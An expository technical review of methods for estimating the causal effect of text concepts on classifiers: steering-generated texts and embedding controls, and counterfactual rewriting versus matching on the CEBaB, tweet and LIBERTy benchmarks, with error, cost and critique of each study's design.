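Steering often changes more than the chosen feature. In one example, the language model Qwen 2.5 replies to a resident who wants to ban leaf blowers, and the researchers strengthen a feature for insults. With the steering strength α at 0, the reply fully supports the ban. At 0.2 it is still polite but argues against the ban, and at 0.5 it ridicules the resident. If readers dislike the last reply, they may be reacting to the insults or to the position on leaf blowers. For this reason, Feldman and colleagues write that steered texts "are not true counterfactuals".

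The usual remedy is to control for the other features, by comparing insulting and polite replies that are otherwise alike. An embedding, a vector meant to represent the whole text, seems a convenient way to do this. But the comparison requires overlap: among texts with the same values of the control variables X̃, some must have the treatment (T = 1) and some must not (T = 0). Formally,

0 < P(T = 1 | X̃) < 1

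A full embedding breaks this condition because it also records whether the reply is insulting. Once we know the embedding, the probability of the treatment is 0 or 1, so an insulting reply has no polite counterpart with the same embedding. In the experiments, a classifier could predict the treatment almost perfectly from the embeddings. A cruder embedding would leave more overlap but might not capture the reply's position on leaf blowers.

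Feldman and colleagues try to remove only the information about the treatment, T. They predict each dimension of the embedding from T and subtract the prediction. If a dimension averages 0.6 in insulting replies and 0.2 in polite ones, an insulting reply with a value of 0.7 is left with about 0.1. Their simpler alternative is to delete the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because steering tends to concentrate the treatment information there.

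They also prove a limit on the error that imperfect controls can cause. Let τ(x̃) be the true average effect among texts whose controls have the value x̃, and τ̃(x̃) the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated texts with that value. Given overlap,

| τ(x̃) − τ̃(x̃) | ≤ 2Lδ

Here δ is an upper limit on how much the other features of treated and untreated texts can differ when the controls are equal. L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of difference in those features. With δ = 0.1 and L = 3, the bias is at most 0.6. The proof in the appendix gives a tighter bound, Lδ, which is 0.3 in this example. A researcher with real texts could not calculate either bound, because nobody observes the other features separately.

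For their simulations, Feldman and colleagues took 300 texts each from the council comments, American political advertisements, and Reddit comments about social groups. They generated 607,500 texts by steering three language models on nine features per dataset, at 25 strengths. After removing incoherent texts, they counted a text as treated if the feature's measured intensity was in the top fifth and as untreated if it was in the bottom fifth. They used a formula with a true average effect of 5 to produce the outcomes, rather than collecting them from readers.

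When they controlled for the full embeddings, the estimates were off by about 4 on average, so most of the effect could disappear. Subtracting the treatment information from each dimension reduced the average bias to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model, and deleting the first principal component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. These figures exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For such features in Qwen 2.5, the average bias was 379 when subtracting from each dimension, compared with 1.8 when controlling for the full embeddings and 0.8 when deleting the first principal component.

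The simulated outcomes also favour the dimension-by-dimension method, because the formula computes them from embeddings after the subtraction. Whatever the subtraction removed therefore can't affect the outcome, although it could affect real readers' ratings. Suppose insults lower a reply's rating by 1 point and opposing the leaf blower ban lowers it by 2, and that 80% of insulting replies but only 40% of polite ones oppose the ban. The average difference in ratings is then 1.8 points, of which 0.8 comes from opposition to the ban. Subtracting each group's average position on the ban leaves both groups with an average of zero, so a linear regression that controls for what remains would still attribute all 1.8 points to the insults.

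## How accurate and how costly the two methods are

In the 2024 paper, rewriting was much more accurate than matching but much slower. In the 2026 *LIBERTy* benchmark, the matching methods tested were more accurate than rewriting, though the comparison has several weaknesses.

### Errors on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues tested both methods on five classifiers of restaurant reviews. They trained three (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) to predict CEBaB's star ratings and prompted the other two, chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, to rate the reviews. Each of the four concepts has three values, so there are six possible changes per concept and 24 in total. The table gives the mean of CEBaB's three distances over all changes and classifiers, for one rewrite or match (K = 1) and for an average over ten.

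| Method | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with an instruction alone | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The scores combine three scales, so they can be used to compare methods but not to measure what fraction of an effect a method gets wrong. All three kinds of rewriting beat every matching method on all five classifiers. T5 did best, though it is far smaller than ChatGPT.

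Approx has an L2 error of 0.81 for BERT both here and in Abraham and colleagues' experiments, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. A single trained match has an error of 0.70 for BERT, slightly lower than the 0.74 for S-Learner, the best of the earlier methods that did not use human edits. T5 has an error of 0.42, compared with 0.45 for Wu and colleagues' proxy model, which also learned from human edits.

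When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidate set, the error of trained matching fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The method can evidently find a very good match if the set includes one, so the main limit is the set's contents. They suggest enriching the set, but for a new review the obvious source of near-copies is a language model, and generating them would bring back the computation that matching avoids.

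### Gains from averaging

Averaging over ten texts lowered the mean error of every method, and it helped the inaccurate ones most. The error fell by 0.12 for random matching, 0.06 for trained matching and 0.04 for T5. As a result, ten random matches (0.54) are nearly as good as one trained match (0.52). For the lobster review, random matching picks reviews at random from those that praise the service. One may be ecstatic and another lukewarm, but the classifier's average output for ten of them is close to its average for all such reviews, so the estimate is mediocre but rarely very wrong.

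The gain is not uniform. For BERT, the norm difference of trained matching rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, while its other two errors fell. Using too many matches also raises the error, because each added match is less similar to the original than the one before. For DistilBERT, the error of trained matching was lowest at around 20 matches, and the benefit had gone by 100. Gat and colleagues describe their choice of ten matches as arbitrary.

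Later rewrites in a list are no worse than earlier ones, but averaging them can remove only the random part of their error. If we treat the scores as root-mean-square errors, which is only roughly right, T5's drop from 0.28 to 0.24 implies that averaging unlimited rewrites would still leave an error of about 0.235. Some of that may come from the reference, which is one person's edit of the review. Gat and colleagues did not score a second person's edit in the same way, so we don't know how low a perfect rewriter's error could be.

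*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes another way to reduce noise for language models that answer questions. The method fits a multinomial logistic regression to a model's answers to original and edited questions, and assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. For example, if gender affects some answers in a CV-screening task, it probably affects others too, though not necessarily in the same direction.

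### A second test, with tweets

Gat and colleagues built another benchmark from 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained classify each tweet as supporting its subject, opposing it or neutral. GPT-4 edited 70% of the tweets to suggest a writer of a certain age, gender or job, such as an elderly farmer, and the researchers made these profiles correlate with the stance. For each of 500 test tweets, GPT-4 wrote six counterfactuals, each changing one of these three traits. The matching methods could only choose tweets whose subject differed from that of the test tweet.

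ChatGPT, given only an instruction, had a mean error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for trained matching and 0.66 for random matching. These averages combine the results for K = 1 and K = 10. Two encoders without the special training scored 0.62, so the training reduced the error by only about 0.03 here. The paper reports 0.66 for Approx, but the twelve scores behind that figure average 0.62.

This test is limited because the reference texts are also edits by a language model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 received nearly identical prompts, except that GPT-4 also had to label the stance. Agreement between two OpenAI models given nearly the same instructions is weak evidence that either produced the true counterfactual.

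ChatGPT's lead was also mostly in estimating the size of the effects. At K = 1, its cosine distances, which measure only errors in direction, were 0.74 and 0.65 for the two explained classifiers, not far below the 0.85 and 0.77 of random matching. One classifier was trained on GPT-4's stance labels, 65% of which were neutral, and the writer's profile affected it only weakly. When the true effects are small, a light edit that barely changes the prediction will have a low L2 error even if it gets the direction wrong.

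### Time and money

The table shows how many seconds each method took for texts of 50 tokens, or word pieces.

| Method | 1 text, K = 1 | 1 text, K = 10 | 100 texts, K = 1 | 100 texts, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained matching | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| T5 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 84 | 102 |
| ChatGPT, instruction alone | 2.45 | 2.95 | 245 | 295 |

Matching was about 80 times as fast as ChatGPT for one text and about 900 times as fast for 100 texts, which Gat and colleagues round to 1,000. ChatGPT and T5 both took 100 times as long for 100 texts as for one, which suggests that the researchers ran them on one text at a time but ran matching on all the texts together. If they had sent ChatGPT twenty requests at once, 100 texts might have taken about 12 seconds, and matching would have been about 45 times as fast.

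Generating ten rewrites took only about 20% longer than generating one, but it costs more money because providers usually charge by the amount of text. The explained model must also process every rewrite, whereas with matching we can compute its predictions for the stored reviews once and reuse them. The extra computation matters if the explained model is a large language model.

Matching also requires work before the first explanation, which the timings don't include. We have to generate the training rewrites, train an encoder for each concept, and keep a collection of texts labeled for the concept. For one concept, if ChatGPT writes ten counterfactuals for each of about 730 training reviews, it produces about 7,300 rewrites, which takes about 36 minutes at the measured speed. If we would otherwise average over ten rewrites per explanation, matching needs fewer rewrites in total once we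 have explained more than about 730 texts, or about 7,300 texts if we would otherwise use one rewrite per explanation.

This calculation excludes the costs of the wrong edits used in training, the labels and the encoder's computing time. But training the encoder without generated text made almost no difference on ordinary reviews, and a user who did that would have no rewrites to pay for.

For an audit of a few hundred texts, matching saves little and roughly doubles the CEBaB error. Rewriting is an even better choice if the audit covers several classifiers, because they can share one set of rewrites. Matching makes more sense for a service that must explain every new prediction in a fraction of a second. Gat and colleagues think the field should not sacrifice efficiency for quality, and they present the gap between their two methods as a problem to work on.

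### Counterfactuals from known equations

Gilat Toker and Ohad Amosy created *LIBERTy* with Calderon and Reichart, but without Feder. They released it in January 2026 and published it that July in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. *LIBERTy* has three datasets of synthetic texts, mostly over 300 words long. In one, a model predicts the risk of workplace violence from an interview with a nurse. In the other two, it diagnoses a patient from a forum post or rates a job applicant's personal statement.

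Toker and colleagues wrote an equation for every concept, so they know exactly what each change should cause. In the job dataset, the applicant's education is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + ε)

where the result must lie between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate), and ε is random noise. The equations are invented, though US labour statistics partly inspired them. Take a Black woman aged 33 to 44, whose codes for race, age and gender are 0, 1 and 0. If her ε is 0.8, the formula gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If we change the gender to male (1) and keep the same ε, it gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the updated concept values, with the same outline and background facts as before and with random sampling turned off. The new text is a structural counterfactual.

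Of the five models being explained, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 were fine-tuned, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were prompted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the texts. The error is again the mean of CEBaB's three distances. Order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of concept changes for which the estimated difference between their effects has the correct sign, so higher is better.

| Method | Mean error | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
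|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

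The most accurate encoder has an advantage when the explained model is DeBERTa, because it is also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o. This similarity does not fully explain the result, since the encoder has a lower error than rewriting in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and explained model. The exception is GPT-4o on the job statements, where the error is 0.43 for rewriting and 0.50 for the encoder.

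Gat and colleagues had tried the same design on CEBaB, with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating, and at K = 1 it scored 0.66, no better than random matching. A plausible reason is that an encoder trained on ratings places reviews with similar ratings close together, so the nearest match tends to get the same prediction as the original, and the estimated effect is too small. Toker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the encoder representations more useful for the task, but this does not explain why it helped on their data and not on CEBaB. They left the 2024 paper's own trained matching out of their comparison as beyond their scope, so its accuracy on *LIBERTy* is unknown.

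### Does CEBaB reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues think rewriting did well on CEBaB because people and language models both edit by changing as few words as they can. On this view, a high score there shows that a model imitates human editors, not that it estimates causal effects. They argue that matching does better on *LIBERTy* because its candidates come from the same data-generating process as the counterfactuals. Gemini received the names of the confounders and mediators but not the equations or examples from the process.

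The CEBaB results give this some support. T5 was trained directly on CEBaB's human edits and beat a far larger model that was given three of them or none, though T5 may simply have learned to edit well.

The explanation fits the *LIBERTy* results less well. Approx holds all the other concepts fixed, including mediators. For the applicant above, it would look for a man with a bachelor's degree and miss the master's degree, just like an editor who changed only the gender. Yet its average error is 0.10 lower than Gemini's, so a failure to pass changes on to the mediators can't explain why rewriting was less accurate than Approx. Leaving the degree unchanged is also usually correct. Under the equation, only about three in ten women with this applicant's race, age group and bachelor's degree would have a master's degree if they were men.

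The result also depends heavily on one dataset. Compared with matching by a general sentence encoder, rewriting has a lower error on the nurse interviews (0.47 against 0.51) and nearly the same error on the job statements (0.52 against 0.50). Its error is much higher only on the medical posts (0.67 against 0.46). On those posts, rewriting's order-faithfulness for Llama 3.1 is 0.10. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so ordinary noise cannot produce such a low figure. Ties are one possible cause. If two different rewrites leave Llama's output exactly the same, the estimated difference is zero, which cannot match the sign of a nonzero reference difference.

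Averaging makes such ties rarer. Toker and colleagues averaged three matches for every matching method but describe no averaging for rewriting, so the comparison seems to have been uneven. On CEBaB, averaging over ten rewrites lowered the error by 0.02 to 0.04. A similar reduction here would still leave rewriting behind the best encoder, but it would bring rewriting close to the two general-purpose encoders.

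The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job statements, called the one that names both confounders and mediators the best, and used it for everything else. But the prompt labelled "Fix All" did better in their results, with an error of 0.54 and order-faithfulness of 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.54 for the one they chose. Despite its label, the printed version of "Fix All" lists the other concepts with a note that some may need to change for consistency, and does not tell Gemini to hold them all fixed.

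Some of the difference between an original and its structural counterfactual has little to do with the concept. In one example, the researchers raise an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium. GPT-4o regenerates the whole statement and adds mentions of leading teams and increasing client engagement. No editor could have foreseen these additions, but any effect they have on the prediction counts towards the reference effect.

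Such accidents should partly cancel when we average over many texts, so rankings of whole concepts are a fairer test. The best encoder put 78% to 88% of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset. Rewriting ordered 77% correctly on the nurse interviews, 60% on the job statements, and only 48% on the medical posts. The order-faithfulness theorem assumes that a rewriter's errors average to zero, and the 48% result suggests that Gemini's did not.

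Toker and colleagues could test their explanation more directly by asking people to edit the *LIBERTy* texts. If those edits scored as badly as Gemini's, the problem would be editing itself rather than Gemini. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the ChatGPT model from the 2024 paper are both several generations old. A newer model might make fewer unintended changes, but it still could not infer an applicant's exact ε from the statement alone.
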